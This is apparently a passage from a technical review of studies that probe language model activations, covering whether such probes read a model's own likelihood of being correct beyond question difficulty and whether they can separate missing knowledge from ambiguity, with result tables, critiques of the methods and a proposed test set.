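The probe's scores fell along with those of the text-only classifier, so part of the probe's original performance came from the same patterns. The probe still scored higher than the classifier in every case, and on ParaRel its lead grew from 0.06 to 0.13. Seo and colleagues take this increase as a sign that the probe makes more use of the model's own state when the patterns are gone.

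That reading wrongly treats AUROC as additive. On the original ParaRel questions, the text-only classifier misranked 17% of pairs, and the probe misranked about 35% fewer. With the subjects separated, the classifier misranked 42%, and the probe misranked about 30% fewer. By this measure, the probe's lead did not grow. The lead may also overstate how much of the information is private to Llama, because a larger text model might recover more from the same questions than sBERT does.

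If a benchmark combines easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training cutoff, "correct" and "before the cutoff" become nearly the same label. A probe can then also score well just by detecting dates, such as a mention of 2025. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* avoids this by adding obscure pre-cutoff questions, which the model often gets wrong, and testing the probe on the pre-cutoff questions alone.

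*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a stronger negative result from a task in which models write conclusions that follow from given premises. A baseline with four features, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, transferred better than every probe that read activations before the answer.

### Models that predict each other

A peer language model is a much better outside reader than sBERT. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026; not the Xiao of *Reverse Probing*) fine-tuned models to predict whether the same model or another one would correctly answer multiple-choice exam questions from the public MMLU benchmark. In the version closest to a question-only probe, the predictor saw the question but no answer. These are the AUROCs for the two largest models.

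| Predictor | Predicting Qwen2.5 72B | Predicting Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.747 |

Qwen was 0.031 better than Llama at predicting Qwen's success, but it was also slightly better at predicting Llama's. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

Averaging the two self-advantages (0.031 and −0.006) gives 0.013 and cancels out the effect of one predictor being better overall. The same calculation gives 0.009 for Qwen2.5 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.005 for Qwen2.5 7B with Qwen3 8B. All three averages are positive, but with about 3,500 test questions, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so the data are equally consistent with a very small self-advantage and with none.

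When the predictors were also given the answer, Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did, with an AUROC of 0.875 against 0.788. Qwen can produce more of the correct answers itself, so it can detect more of Llama's mistakes without any self-knowledge.

Fine-tuning changes the model, so a fine-tuned model might fail to use a signal that a probe could have read from the original activations. Partly to address this, Xiao and colleagues also compared five models without any further training. Qwen3 8B was the best at predicting the correctness of all five, and it predicted Mistral 7B's correctness far better than Mistral did (0.844 against 0.633). General ability again mattered more than whose answers the model was judging.

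*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found a similar result in a related experiment, which trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. After training, each model predicted the other about as well as it predicted itself.

### Testing probes where models disagree

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison for static probes, between a self-probe and an external probe. Both predict whether a target model will answer correctly. The self-probe reads the target's activations, while the external probe reads those of another model given the same question. Both are trained on the target's results, so both can learn which subjects the target is weak on.

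The three main models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each served both as a target and as a source of activations for external probes of the other two. A text-embedding model of similar size provided another external probe. The questions came from three factual sets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, without its supporting documents) and two mathematics sets (MATH and GSM1K). The models answered with greedy decoding and had room to write out their full reasoning on the mathematics questions. The probes were logistic regressions on the activations at the last token of the question, taken at every fifth layer.

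On the full test sets, the self-probes had no consistent advantage. Gemma's self-probe led on factual questions, but Gemma's activations were also usually the best external source for predicting the other two models. As with Qwen in the previous experiment, Gemma's activations seem to be more useful for predicting models in general.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models masked a real difference. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. If Gemma's activations reveal whether Gemma will answer a factual question correctly, they also help predict whether Llama will, because the two usually succeed or fail together. An external probe reading Gemma's activations could therefore predict Llama's correctness well by detecting information about Gemma's own correctness.

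They therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one of the two models was right and the other wrong. They did not retrain the probes on this subset, because a retrained probe could learn to reverse the external model's signal. For TriviaQA, the subset had about 1,600 to 2,300 of the 10,000 questions, depending on the pair of models.

The table gives the self-probe's AUROC minus that of the best external probe, averaged over layers. This version adds a larger model, Qwen3 32B, as both a target and an external source. An asterisk marks differences that were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

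| Target | Mintaka, all | Mintaka, disagree | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagree | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.017* | +0.023 | +0.018* | +0.034* | +0.021* | +0.025* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.002 | +0.032* | 0.000 | +0.018* | −0.012 | +0.020* |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.005 | +0.016 | −0.010 | +0.015* | −0.007 | +0.015* |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.014 | 0.000 | −0.010 | +0.022* | −0.006 | +0.015* |

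When the external sources were only the three smaller language models and the embedding model, all nine factual comparisons on disagreements were significant. Two of the nine lost significance when Qwen3 32B was added, so the result depends on which external models are used. If each probe is read at its best layer instead of averaged over layers, the factual differences range from 0.005 to 0.081.

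The self-probes' advantage disappeared in mathematics. On MATH, they trailed the best external probes by 0.004 to 0.011 on disagreements. On GSM1K, they also trailed on the full test set, by 0.011 to 0.025. For the three smaller models, GSM1K's disagreement subsets had only about 140 to 220 questions, too few for a precise estimate.

The depth at which the factual advantage appears is consistent with a memory lookup. The advantage was almost zero in the early layers, became reliably positive between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network, and then grew. For MATH, the difference stayed near zero at every depth.

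Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%, meaning that the self-probe closed about 5% of the gap between the external probe's AUROC and a perfect score, not that its AUROC was 0.05 higher. Both probes did poorly on these questions. The reported percentages imply AUROCs on factual disagreements of about 0.48 to 0.57 for the self-probes and about 0.46 to 0.56 for the best external probes. On the full factual sets, both were mostly between 0.73 and 0.81.

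### Whether the disagreement test is fair

One objection to testing on disagreements is that it may penalize an external probe for carrying information about its own model. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions. Both are right on 400, both are wrong on 400, and each model alone is right on another 100. An external probe that perfectly tracks its own model's success would predict the target model's success with an AUROC of 0.80 on the full set. On the 200 questions where the models disagree, it would be wrong every time, with an AUROC of 0.

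Ashuach and colleagues answer a different objection, that disagreements are simply harder questions. They argue that harder questions should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the external probes lost more performance. But a reversed signal would also hurt the external probes more, so their argument is inconclusive.

Despite this objection, a consistent advantage on disagreements is still evidence that some models carry private information. This penalty can arise only if the external probe's activations contain information about their own model's success beyond what the two models share. The advantage doesn't show that the target is one of the models with private information, and its size combines what the self-probe gains with what the external probe loses.

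The penalty may explain some of the results, but probably not all of them. For Llama on TriviaQA, the self-probe's AUROC was about 0.50, no better than chance, and it led only because the best external probe fell slightly below chance, to about 0.49. For Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, both probes were above chance, at about 0.57 and 0.56, so the external signal was not reversed overall. The self-probe had no advantage on MATH, which also suggests that the test doesn't automatically produce one.

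A related worry is that difficulty may still matter among the disagreements. In the Rasch model, a simple standard model of exam results, the odds that model A answers a question of difficulty d correctly are e^(a − d), where a is the model's ability. For model B they are e^(b − d). If the two succeed or fail independently once d is fixed, then among questions where they disagree, the odds that A is the one that is right are

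e^(a − d) / e^(b − d) = e^(a − b).

Difficulty cancels out, as the test requires, unless one model's success falls more steeply with difficulty than the other's. In that case, the model with the gentler decline will tend to be right on the harder questions in the subset, and a probe that has learned to expect success on easy questions will rank those in the subset backwards.

This seems to have happened with Llama on MATH, where both probes had AUROCs of about 0.38 to 0.39, meaning they tended to rank problems Llama got wrong above those it got right. For that model, the comparison probably still measured difficulty, with the sign reversed.

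A third model would provide a fairer external probe. A researcher could use Qwen's activations to predict which of Gemma and Llama is right, since selecting questions on which those two disagree does not directly reverse Qwen's own signal. Another option is to keep the full test set and compare a probe that reads only the external model's activations with one that also reads the target's. This comparison would not penalize either set of activations, and any reliable gain from adding the target's would show that they contain something the external probe could not recover.

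### What the private part might be

If a self-probe has a small advantage on facts, it may come from the model recognising names. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, written as "This text discusses…", and trained probes on the target model's activations for these sentences. On the factual sets, the probes kept 54% to 75% of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained on the full questions. Much of the signal therefore seems to be familiarity with what the question mentions, but the test does not show how much of it is shared with other models. Probes for MATH kept 76%, probably because words such as "eigenvalue" indicate the topic, while those for GSM1K fell to chance.

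Alternatively, the probe may detect how strongly the model favors one answer. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They then compared the predictions with the probability that the original model gave to the correct option, and with how concentrated its probabilities were on any single option, right or wrong.

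On arithmetic questions close to the training data, the predictions tracked accuracy more closely than concentration. For Qwen3.5 9B, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with concentration. On medical questions from unfamiliar topics, the correlation was higher with concentration (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model gave high scores to many questions on which it consistently chose the same wrong option.

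This pattern makes sense if training teaches the model to use two signals, the link between topic and accuracy and the concentration of its own output. An outside reader could also learn the first from past results, but it stops being useful when the topics change. The model can still use concentration on new topics because it is a property of the model's own output. Yax and colleagues retrained the models and did not compare them with outside readers, so this explanation is only tentative for static probes. If it holds, a model-specific signal would still miss the error on the Australia question, where the model answers Sydney every time. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) raises a similar concern about the model's judgement of its own answers.

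### Human difficulty and the model's success

Lugoloobi and colleagues could predict how hard competition mathematics problems are for students more accurately than they could predict a model's own success rate. Predictions of the model's success rate get worse as it reasons for longer. The table shows the results for GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model with three levels of reasoning effort, and for a text-only baseline that uses word frequencies.

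| Reasoning effort | Students' difficulty, probe | Students' difficulty, text | Model's success rate, probe | Model's success rate, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Medium | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| High | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The activations contain a better estimate of how hard students find a problem than of how often the model will solve it. Part of the difference probably comes from the labels. The student ratings are based on many exam results, while each success rate for GPT-OSS is based on only five answers. As the model improves, it answers more problems correctly all five times, which leaves the probe less variation to predict. The text baseline also declines, from 0.42 to 0.25, so the drop in the probe's score doesn't necessarily mean that the activations are losing information.

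Longer reasoning may still make success harder to predict, because more of the outcome depends on steps the model takes after the probe reads its activations. Across three other mathematics sets, GPT-OSS's majority-answer accuracy rose from 86.6% at low effort to 92.0% at high effort, while the AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network reached 0.76 at high effort, so the activations still contained some of the signal that a linear probe could no longer easily read.

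The probes predicted the model's failures better than the student ratings did at all three levels of reasoning effort, which is the best evidence that they read more than the difficulty of the question. The correlation between the probe's predictions and the student ratings also fell from about 0.65 to 0.45 as reasoning effort rose, so the probe had clearly learned something other than how difficult people find the questions.

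That doesn't mean the information is private to the model. Unlike the student ratings, the probe was trained on this model's results, and a predictor trained on the same results without access to the model's activations might also have beaten the ratings. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested one such predictor, a word-frequency baseline, and the probe beat it by 0.15 to 0.19 on success rates. They did not test a predictor that used another language model's activations.

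Ashuach and colleagues did try this on MATH, and the external probes performed as well as the self-probes. The two studies used different models and problems, but together they suggest that the math problems a model gets right can differ from the ones people find easy, and that another model's activations can still predict which ones it gets right.

### Holding the question fixed

Comparing several answers to the same question holds difficulty constant. If a model answers the Kazakhstan question correctly six times and incorrectly four times, pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives 24 pairs. The within-question AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the probe scores the correct answer higher.

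This test can't evaluate a probe that reads only the question. The model's activations at the end of the question are the same for all ten answers, because the random choices come later, so the probe gives every answer the same score and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The test needs a probe that reads activations during or after the answer. It therefore measures whether the probe detects that a particular attempt is going well, and a good result does not show that a question-only probe reads more than difficulty.

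An ordinary AUROC barely measures whether a probe can tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question, because nearly all the pairs it compares come from different questions. With 1,000 questions and ten answers to each, half of them correct overall, there are 25 million pairs of right and wrong answers. Even if every question had five right and five wrong answers, only 25,000 of those pairs, or 0.1%, would come from the same question.

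Xi and colleagues calculated both AUROCs for their probe, which reads the activations just before the answer. The within-question AUROC was about 0.65, which is 0.07 to 0.24 below the overall AUROC, depending on the dataset. Counting how often the model gave each answer did at least as well within questions. When they used the probe to choose among several answers, it did about as well as a majority vote.

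*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports a more detailed test on Ouro-RLTT, a looped model that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The model answered synthetic logic questions. The probe read the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the reasoning, and the test included only attempts that had not yet stated an answer.

In the first test, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the probabilities of the generated tokens, but a baseline using only prompt length and the number of proof steps reached 0.686. Kirin then generated 1,164 new questions and added six features of each question to the baseline. The baseline scored 0.681, the probe 0.683 and the two combined 0.734. Adding the probe to the baseline therefore raised the AUROC by 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so the gain could be zero.

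When comparing a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. Question difficulty cannot explain this result. However, a simple classifier using the words of the same 48 tokens scored 75%, so the information was already available in the text.

Kirin also found that the probe's accuracy depended on which attempt answered first. The wrong attempt answered first in 78% of the pairs from the new questions. The probe was right in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the rest, so it may mostly have detected attempts that were about to answer too soon. The probe was right in 53% of pairs on GSM8K and in 57% on a second version of the model, and neither result was clearly different from chance.

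Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, compared code that passed its tests with code that failed on the same programming problem. They used diffusion language models, which start from a partly masked text and revise it over several steps instead of writing one token after another. In six such models, the best within-problem AUROCs ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82.

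To test whether the probes responded only to coding style, Miglani and colleagues made small changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=". For one model, DiffuCoder 7B, the probe still distinguished working from broken versions, with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.69 on two sets of problems. This is better evidence that the probe read something about correctness, although its input included the changed code.

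The model's own confidence did about as well as the probe. For DiffuCoder, the probe had an AUROC of 0.842 and the entropy of the output tokens had 0.838, but this comparison used only 19 problems. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right, the probe had an AUROC of 0.677 and output confidence had 0.703. The researchers also chose the probe's layer using the same scores they reported, which favours the probe.

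### A checklist of controls

A researcher who wants to claim that a probe reads more than difficulty should run the following controls:

- Train text-only classifiers on the same labels and questions as the probe. They should include a strong text-embedding model as well as simple features such as length, topic, format and dates.
- Repeat the test with separate topics in the training and test sets, and without yes/no or two-option questions.
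- Check a sample of the grades by hand. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* found that keyword-based grading can create an apparent internal signal, because the grade itself partly depends on the wording of the answer.
- Train external probes on the activations of several other models, including at least one that is more capable than the target.
- Use every model both as a target and as an external source, so that a generally better reader does not pass for a model with self-knowledge.
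- On questions where two models disagree, report the AUROC of each probe as well as the difference, and include a probe on a third model's activations.
- On the full test set, measure how much the target's activations add to the best external probe, with a confidence interval from resampling whole questions.
- Repeat the comparison on borderline questions. Choose them by the model's success rate over a separate set of sampled answers, not by one probe's scores.
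- If the probe reads activations during or after the answer, compare right and wrong answers to the same question. Give a text classifier exactly the same tokens, and include the model's output confidence and the agreement among its answers as baselines.

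## Testing whether the probe separates missing knowledge from ambiguity

A probe can provide information that no outside reader has and still not detect missing knowledge. Suppose someone asks a model which country the city of Šabac is in, and the model gives Serbia (correct) and Croatia a probability of 0.5 each. Asked the same about Córdoba, it gives Spain and Argentina 0.5 each, because both countries have a well-known city of that name. A map would settle the first question, but the person would have to specify which Córdoba they meant before anyone could answer the second.

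### Two questions with the same output probabilities

Both questions have the same output confidence (0.5) and entropy (0.69 nats). If the answer key lists only Spain for Córdoba, they also have the same success rate. A probe trained on entropy or correctness therefore receives the same labels for both, and its loss is lowest when it gives them the same score, even if their activations differ.

An answer key that accepts both countries helps only partly. The success rate for Córdoba rises to 1, so a correctness probe should learn to give that question a high score. Questions with one well-known answer would also score high, so the score wouldn't show that the Córdoba question was ambiguous.

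Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, give a formula for the difference. Let P be the model's distribution over the next token and P* that of an ideal model with no gaps in its knowledge. They define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the two, which splits into two parts:

−Σ P* ln P = H(P*) + KL(P* ‖ P)

The first part is the entropy of the ideal distribution, which extra knowledge would not remove. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the ideal one. The following calculation for the two cities uses whole answers instead of tokens and assumes an ideal model that splits its probability evenly between the two Córdobas.

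| | Córdoba | Šabac |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | Spain 0.5, Argentina 0.5 | Serbia 0.5, Croatia 0.5 |
| Ideal probabilities | Spain 0.5, Argentina 0.5 | Serbia 1 |
| Ambiguity, H(P*) | 0.69 | 0 |
| Missing knowledge, KL(P* ‖ P) | 0 | 0.69 |
| Total | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The total uncertainty is the same, but the split between missing knowledge and ambiguity is reversed. Nobody knows P* for real text, so a test needs a substitute for it.

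### A larger model as the stand-in

In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a larger model to classify a small model's uncertainty. They worked with ordinary text instead of questions. Many words can follow "Vänern is" in such text, but the next word is almost fixed after "Vänern is the largest lake in". If the small model is unsure of the next token and the larger one is confident, they count the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. If both are unsure, they call it "aleatoric-like".

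The two models' entropies are strongly correlated, so a probe could do well just by estimating the small model's entropy. To prevent this, the researchers kept only tokens for which that entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, about as uncertain as a choice among four to eight equally likely tokens. In the main experiments, the larger model's entropy had to be either below 0.2 bits or within 0.1 bits of the small model's. They also balanced the two classes so that they were the same size and each preceding token was equally common in both.

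The text came from Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so that the larger model could not have memorised them. The probes take the small model's middle-layer activations as input. The last three columns of the table show probes trained on Wikipedia and applied unchanged to other text.

| Small and large model | Best entropy cutoff | Linear probe, Wikipedia | Q&A forums | Code | European Parliament |
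|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, 30B | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| LLaMA 7B, 65B | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Pythia 1.4B, 12B | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

These AUROCs are high, and the entropy control worked, since the small model's entropy predicts the labels little better than chance. A stronger baseline, which fine-tuned the small model's output layer to imitate the larger model, reached 0.63 to 0.75. The probes therefore use information that the spread of the output does not contain.

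The Wikipedia figures alone do not show that the probe detects the model's knowledge of what is knowable. Ahdritz and colleagues repeated the test on a Pythia model saved after 9,000 of its 143,000 training steps. A linear probe on its last layer had an AUROC of 0.91 on Wikipedia and 0.57 on code, compared with 0.86 and 0.75 for the finished model. They suggest that a weaker small model lets more obvious cases through the filter, which could explain part of the high Wikipedia score. Patterns in the text may also explain part of it, so the transfer results are better evidence.

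The task is also harder without the artificial gap between the classes. When the researchers split all tokens in the band at 1 bit of large-model entropy, the linear probe's AUROC for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell to 0.83, and its accuracy near the cutoff was about 50%.

Tokens that only the larger model is sure of are rare as they naturally occur in text. The researchers trained linear regressions to predict the larger model's entropy and flagged tokens with predicted entropy below 1 bit. In the basic version, 69% of the flags were correct, but the method found only 2% of the tokens it should have flagged. The most sensitive variant, a small neural network, found 27%, but about half of its flags were wrong.

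### Whether the model adopts an answer from its prompt

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no training. They took the small model's most likely next tokens and, for each one, built a prompt containing the original text, that token, a marker for a new document and the original text again. They then measured the entropy of the model's next-token prediction at the end of each prompt and kept the lowest value. They expected a model that lacks a fact to copy the token from the prompt, but a model to keep its probability spread over several tokens when the text has several plausible continuations.

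A small model was trained on artificial questions, each beginning with a bit that marked its type. Questions of the first type had a random answer that stayed fixed, while questions of the second type got a new random answer every time. When the prompt supplied an answer, the model adopted it for the first type, even if it was wrong, and ignored it for the second.

The effect was weaker on real text. For LLaMA 7B, the AUROC was 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the model's original entropy. The AUROC was 0.61 with LLaMA 30B as the small model. Leaving out the document marker reduced the 7B result to 0.56. The method failed for the Pythia models (0.53 to 0.54 on Wikipedia) because they repeat almost anything in the prompt.

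Replacing the likely tokens with random ones still gave 0.61, so some of the signal comes from a general tendency to copy. The logic is also less clear for ambiguous questions than for open text, because a document that places Córdoba in Argentina suggests which Córdoba the user means. The model may adopt that answer even if it wasn't missing any knowledge.

### What the larger model does not know

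The design's weak point is that the larger model also lacks some knowledge. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their aleatoric-like class is a catch-all for open choices, facts that neither model has learned, and mixtures of the two. In one of their examples, a biography of Anastas Ngjela breaks off partway through what appears to be the date of death. That date has only one correct continuation, but LLaMA 30B's prediction was uncertain, so the token went into the aleatoric-like class. Articles written after the models' training probably contain many such facts.

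Suppose a tenth of that class consists of facts that neither model knows. An overall AUROC of 0.93 could then combine 0.98 against the open choices with about 0.5 against those unknown facts. That would be ideal for a detector of missing knowledge, which should score a fact the same whether or not the larger model knows it. But a probe could also reach 0.93 by predicting what larger models tend to know, in which case it would separate facts that only the larger model knows from facts that neither knows. The published figures do not distinguish the two cases.

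A larger reference model would have learned more facts, which would reduce this problem. It might also cause the opposite problem, because a model that has memorised an arbitrary passage predicts every word of it with high confidence, and the labels would mark words that could have been different as knowable. In the LLaMA experiments, choosing 30B or 65B as the reference model made little difference.

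The researchers tried to avoid the stand-in by building questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Some prompts asked for something with one correct answer, such as the country where Stockholm is located. Others had at least five correct answers, such as a prompt asking for something located in Sweden. The researchers did not manage to write a varied enough set of prompts, and the models often failed to respond as intended.

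### Labels that mark ambiguity directly

Another option is to use questions that people have labeled as ambiguous, such as those in *AmbigQA*, a public dataset based on Wikipedia. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) trained linear probes on this dataset and a similar one, SituatedQA, and found that they accurately separated ambiguous from unambiguous questions. Probes that used only a few entries of the activation vector, or just one in some models, did almost as well as probes that used the whole vector, and the same entries worked on both datasets.

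So the activations contain information about ambiguity. But that comparison is between ambiguous and clear questions, regardless of what the model knows about them. A probe that detects ambiguity could still fail to distinguish it from missing knowledge, for example if it responds to any question that is hard for the model to interpret.

Hager and colleagues tested whether ambiguity labels could teach a probe to recognise unreliable answers. Probes trained on 1,000 AmbigQA questions did better than their base probe in 8 of 12 settings, while probes trained on a deliberately damaged copy of the model did better in 11. The difference between 8 and 11 is weak evidence with so few settings, but ambiguity training also often lowered AUROC severely. This fits the view that activations represent missing knowledge and ambiguity differently, although a probe could also have failed to transfer because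 it had learned how AmbigQA's questions are worded.

### A better-prompted model as the stand-in

Bakman and colleagues replace P* with the same model given a perfect prompt. The weights are identical, so only the activations differ, and they prove that

KL(P* ‖ P) ≤ 2‖W‖ · ‖h* − h‖,

where h and h* are the last-layer activations with the ordinary and the perfect prompt, and W is the matrix that turns activations into token scores. A small distance between h and h* therefore guarantees that little knowledge or ability is missing. A large distance guarantees nothing, because the formula gives only an upper limit.

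Nobody can find the perfect prompt, so the researchers guessed which features of the activations would differ most. They studied questions that come with a supporting text and chose three features, each defined by a pair of contrasting prompts:

- reliance on the text ("look at the context" against "use your own knowledge")
- comprehension of the text (the text with the right answer added against the text alone)
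- honesty ("be honest" against "be a liar")

For each feature, they took the differences in activations between the two prompts and extracted the main direction of variation. They then used 256 answers labelled right or wrong to choose a layer for each direction and a weight for each feature.

The tests covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets: research papers, Wikipedia passages and long stories. AUROCs for detecting wrong answers ranged from 0.651 to 0.780. The method beat semantic entropy in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and it beat a neural-network probe on the activations in five. It also transferred better between datasets than that probe did.

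These results support the method as an error detector but not as a way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The formula excludes ambiguity from the quantity it estimates, but the researchers fitted and tested the estimate on whether answers were correct, without a separate set of ambiguous questions. If an answer key accepts only one reading of an ambiguous question, fitting the score to that key will make it count ambiguity as error. The individual features also performed inconsistently. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, reliance on the text scored 0.61 for Mistral on research papers and −0.17 for Llama on stories.

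The stand-in would be less suitable for questions without a supporting text. The perfect prompt is one fixed text used for all questions, so it cannot supply every fact the model never learned. With that prompt, the model would probably still be split between Serbia and Croatia, and the formula would count the missing fact as ambiguity.

### Separate directions for separate causes

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, tried to identify the cause of uncertainty as well as its amount. They distinguished ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. They sorted published lists of words that express doubt and certainty into these four categories, and for each word calculated the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce it. For each category, they then subtracted the average certainty direction from the average doubt direction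 to get an axis. The method uses no correctness labels.

To get a single score, they read all four axes at the point where the model finished its reasoning and multiplied the result by the average entropy of the reasoning tokens. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral 1.1 on four sets of questions, including TriviaQA and olympiad mathematics. The score detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.711, but output length alone reached 0.686. Among answers of similar length, the combined score had AUROCs of 0.684, 0.710 and 0.683 for the three models, compared with 0.661, 0.689 and 0.626 for average entropy, so the axes add some information about errors. The test combines the axes into one number and compares it with correctness, so it does not check whether the ambiguity axis detects ambiguity.

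In a smaller experiment that comes closer to that check, Braun and colleagues wrote twelve pairs of prompts for each category, with the prompts in each pair differing in one detail. In one ambiguous prompt, a morning van holds 40 crates, an evening van holds 64, and "it", which could mean either van, was loaded to three quarters of capacity. The matching prompt names the morning van. In one incomplete prompt, a bill includes a handling charge that nobody recorded, while the matching prompt gives the charge as 85 pounds.

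The researchers averaged the difference in Qwen3.5's activations over the twelve pairs and looked up which words ranked highest for the resulting direction. Out of 248,320 vocabulary items, "ambiguous" ranked second for the ambiguity direction. High-ranking words for the incompleteness direction included words for "cannot" and "unable" in several languages. Random directions produced no meaningful words.

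The directions for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence overlapped substantially, with cosines of 0.51 to 0.65. This may be because all three include a general sign that something is wrong with the question. Noise from using only twelve pairs may hide some of the overlap. For these three categories, the researchers read the activations after the model had finished reasoning. By then the model may have written that the question was ambiguous, and the direction could reflect those words.

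The incomplete prompts also differ from the Šabac question. The handling charge is missing from the prompt, and the model could not supply it however much it knew. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of flawed question, rather than a flawed question and a sound one that the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

Braun and colleagues also added the category directions to the activations, and the model became hesitant even about simple questions. The directions can therefore affect what the model writes, but this doesn't make the labels on individual words reliable. When Qwen3.5 answered a question about Hamlet, the method assigned the word "play" mainly to ambiguity and a final "her" to general uncertainty, and there is no independent way to check either label.

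### Disagreement among people

People's disagreement about the answer to a question might be another stand-in for uncertainty that knowledge cannot remove. In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this disagreement from the activations of 30 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They used 421 four-option general-knowledge questions that older adults had answered. For every layer, they trained a linear regression on the last token's activations to predict the entropy of people's answers or their average response time.

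For Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the actual entropy of people's answers was about 0.6 at the best layer, compared with 0.32 for the best measure based on the model's output probabilities. This was the largest gap for any model, and the comparison favours the probe because the researchers fitted it to the human data but used the output measures unchanged. In nearly all models, the probes predicted the entropy of people's answers better than they predicted people's response times, and the difference usually appeared around the middle layers.

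The result concerns input difficulty more than ambiguity. The questions had definite answers, such as which band Paul McCartney belonged to, and people probably disagreed mostly because some of them did not know. High entropy can come from either missing knowledge or ambiguity, in people as in models. The researchers also had 8,724 opinion questions with no right answer, where ignorance could not explain the disagreement. The models' output measures correlated only very weakly with human entropy on these questions, and the researchers did not train probes on them.

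### Why cleaned datasets cannot settle the question

Many studies avoid the problem by removing ambiguous questions. Chen and colleagues ask a model whether it can answer before it writes anything. They use datasets that they assume contain little ambiguity and treat the rest as negligible. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) uses only multiple-choice questions for a similar reason. This is sensible when the aim is to predict errors, but it leaves no ambiguous questions for testing whether a probe can distinguish missing knowledge from ambiguity.

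A score that measures only how widely the model's answers are spread could have a perfect AUROC for detecting missing knowledge when tested on 100 questions the model knows and 100 it doesn't, with no ambiguous ones. If we add 100 ambiguous questions for which the model knows both answers and splits evenly between them, the score cannot separate these from the unknown ones, so its AUROC falls to 0.75. If we compare only the ambiguous and the unknown questions, the AUROC is 0.5. The first test alone would therefore have misled us about what the score measures.

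### A test set that could settle it

None of these studies compared ambiguous questions with unknown ones while holding the spread of the model's answers equal. A researcher could do this with questions about cities, because a single template serves for every case:

| | Model knows the facts | Model lacks the facts |
|---|---|---|
| One city has the name | Lyon | Šabac |
| Two cities share the name | Córdoba | A name shared by two obscure towns |

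The main comparison is between questions like the one about Córdoba and questions like the one about Šabac. The other two cells show whether the probe responds to ambiguity, missing knowledge or both.

The researcher has to check each label against the model's behaviour. For Córdoba, the model should give the right country both when the question mentions the Great Mosque and when it includes a detail that identifies the Argentine city. For Šabac, a list of place names should confirm that only one city has that name, and adding an encyclopedia entry to the prompt should change the model's answer to Serbia.

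Next, each ambiguous question must be matched with a question whose answer the model doesn't know. Once answers are grouped by meaning, the two questions should have nearly the same entropy and the same probability for the leading answer. The match should hold on a fresh set of samples, and entropy alone should have an AUROC close to 0.5 for distinguishing the two kinds of question in the matched set.

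A name's fame is the hardest variable to control. Córdoba is better known than Šabac, so a probe that responds to famous names would separate the two without detecting either ambiguity or missing knowledge. The pairs should therefore also match in how often the names appear in ordinary text. Text-only classifiers and external probes are still needed as baselines, because another model may also encode the fact that there are two Córdobas.

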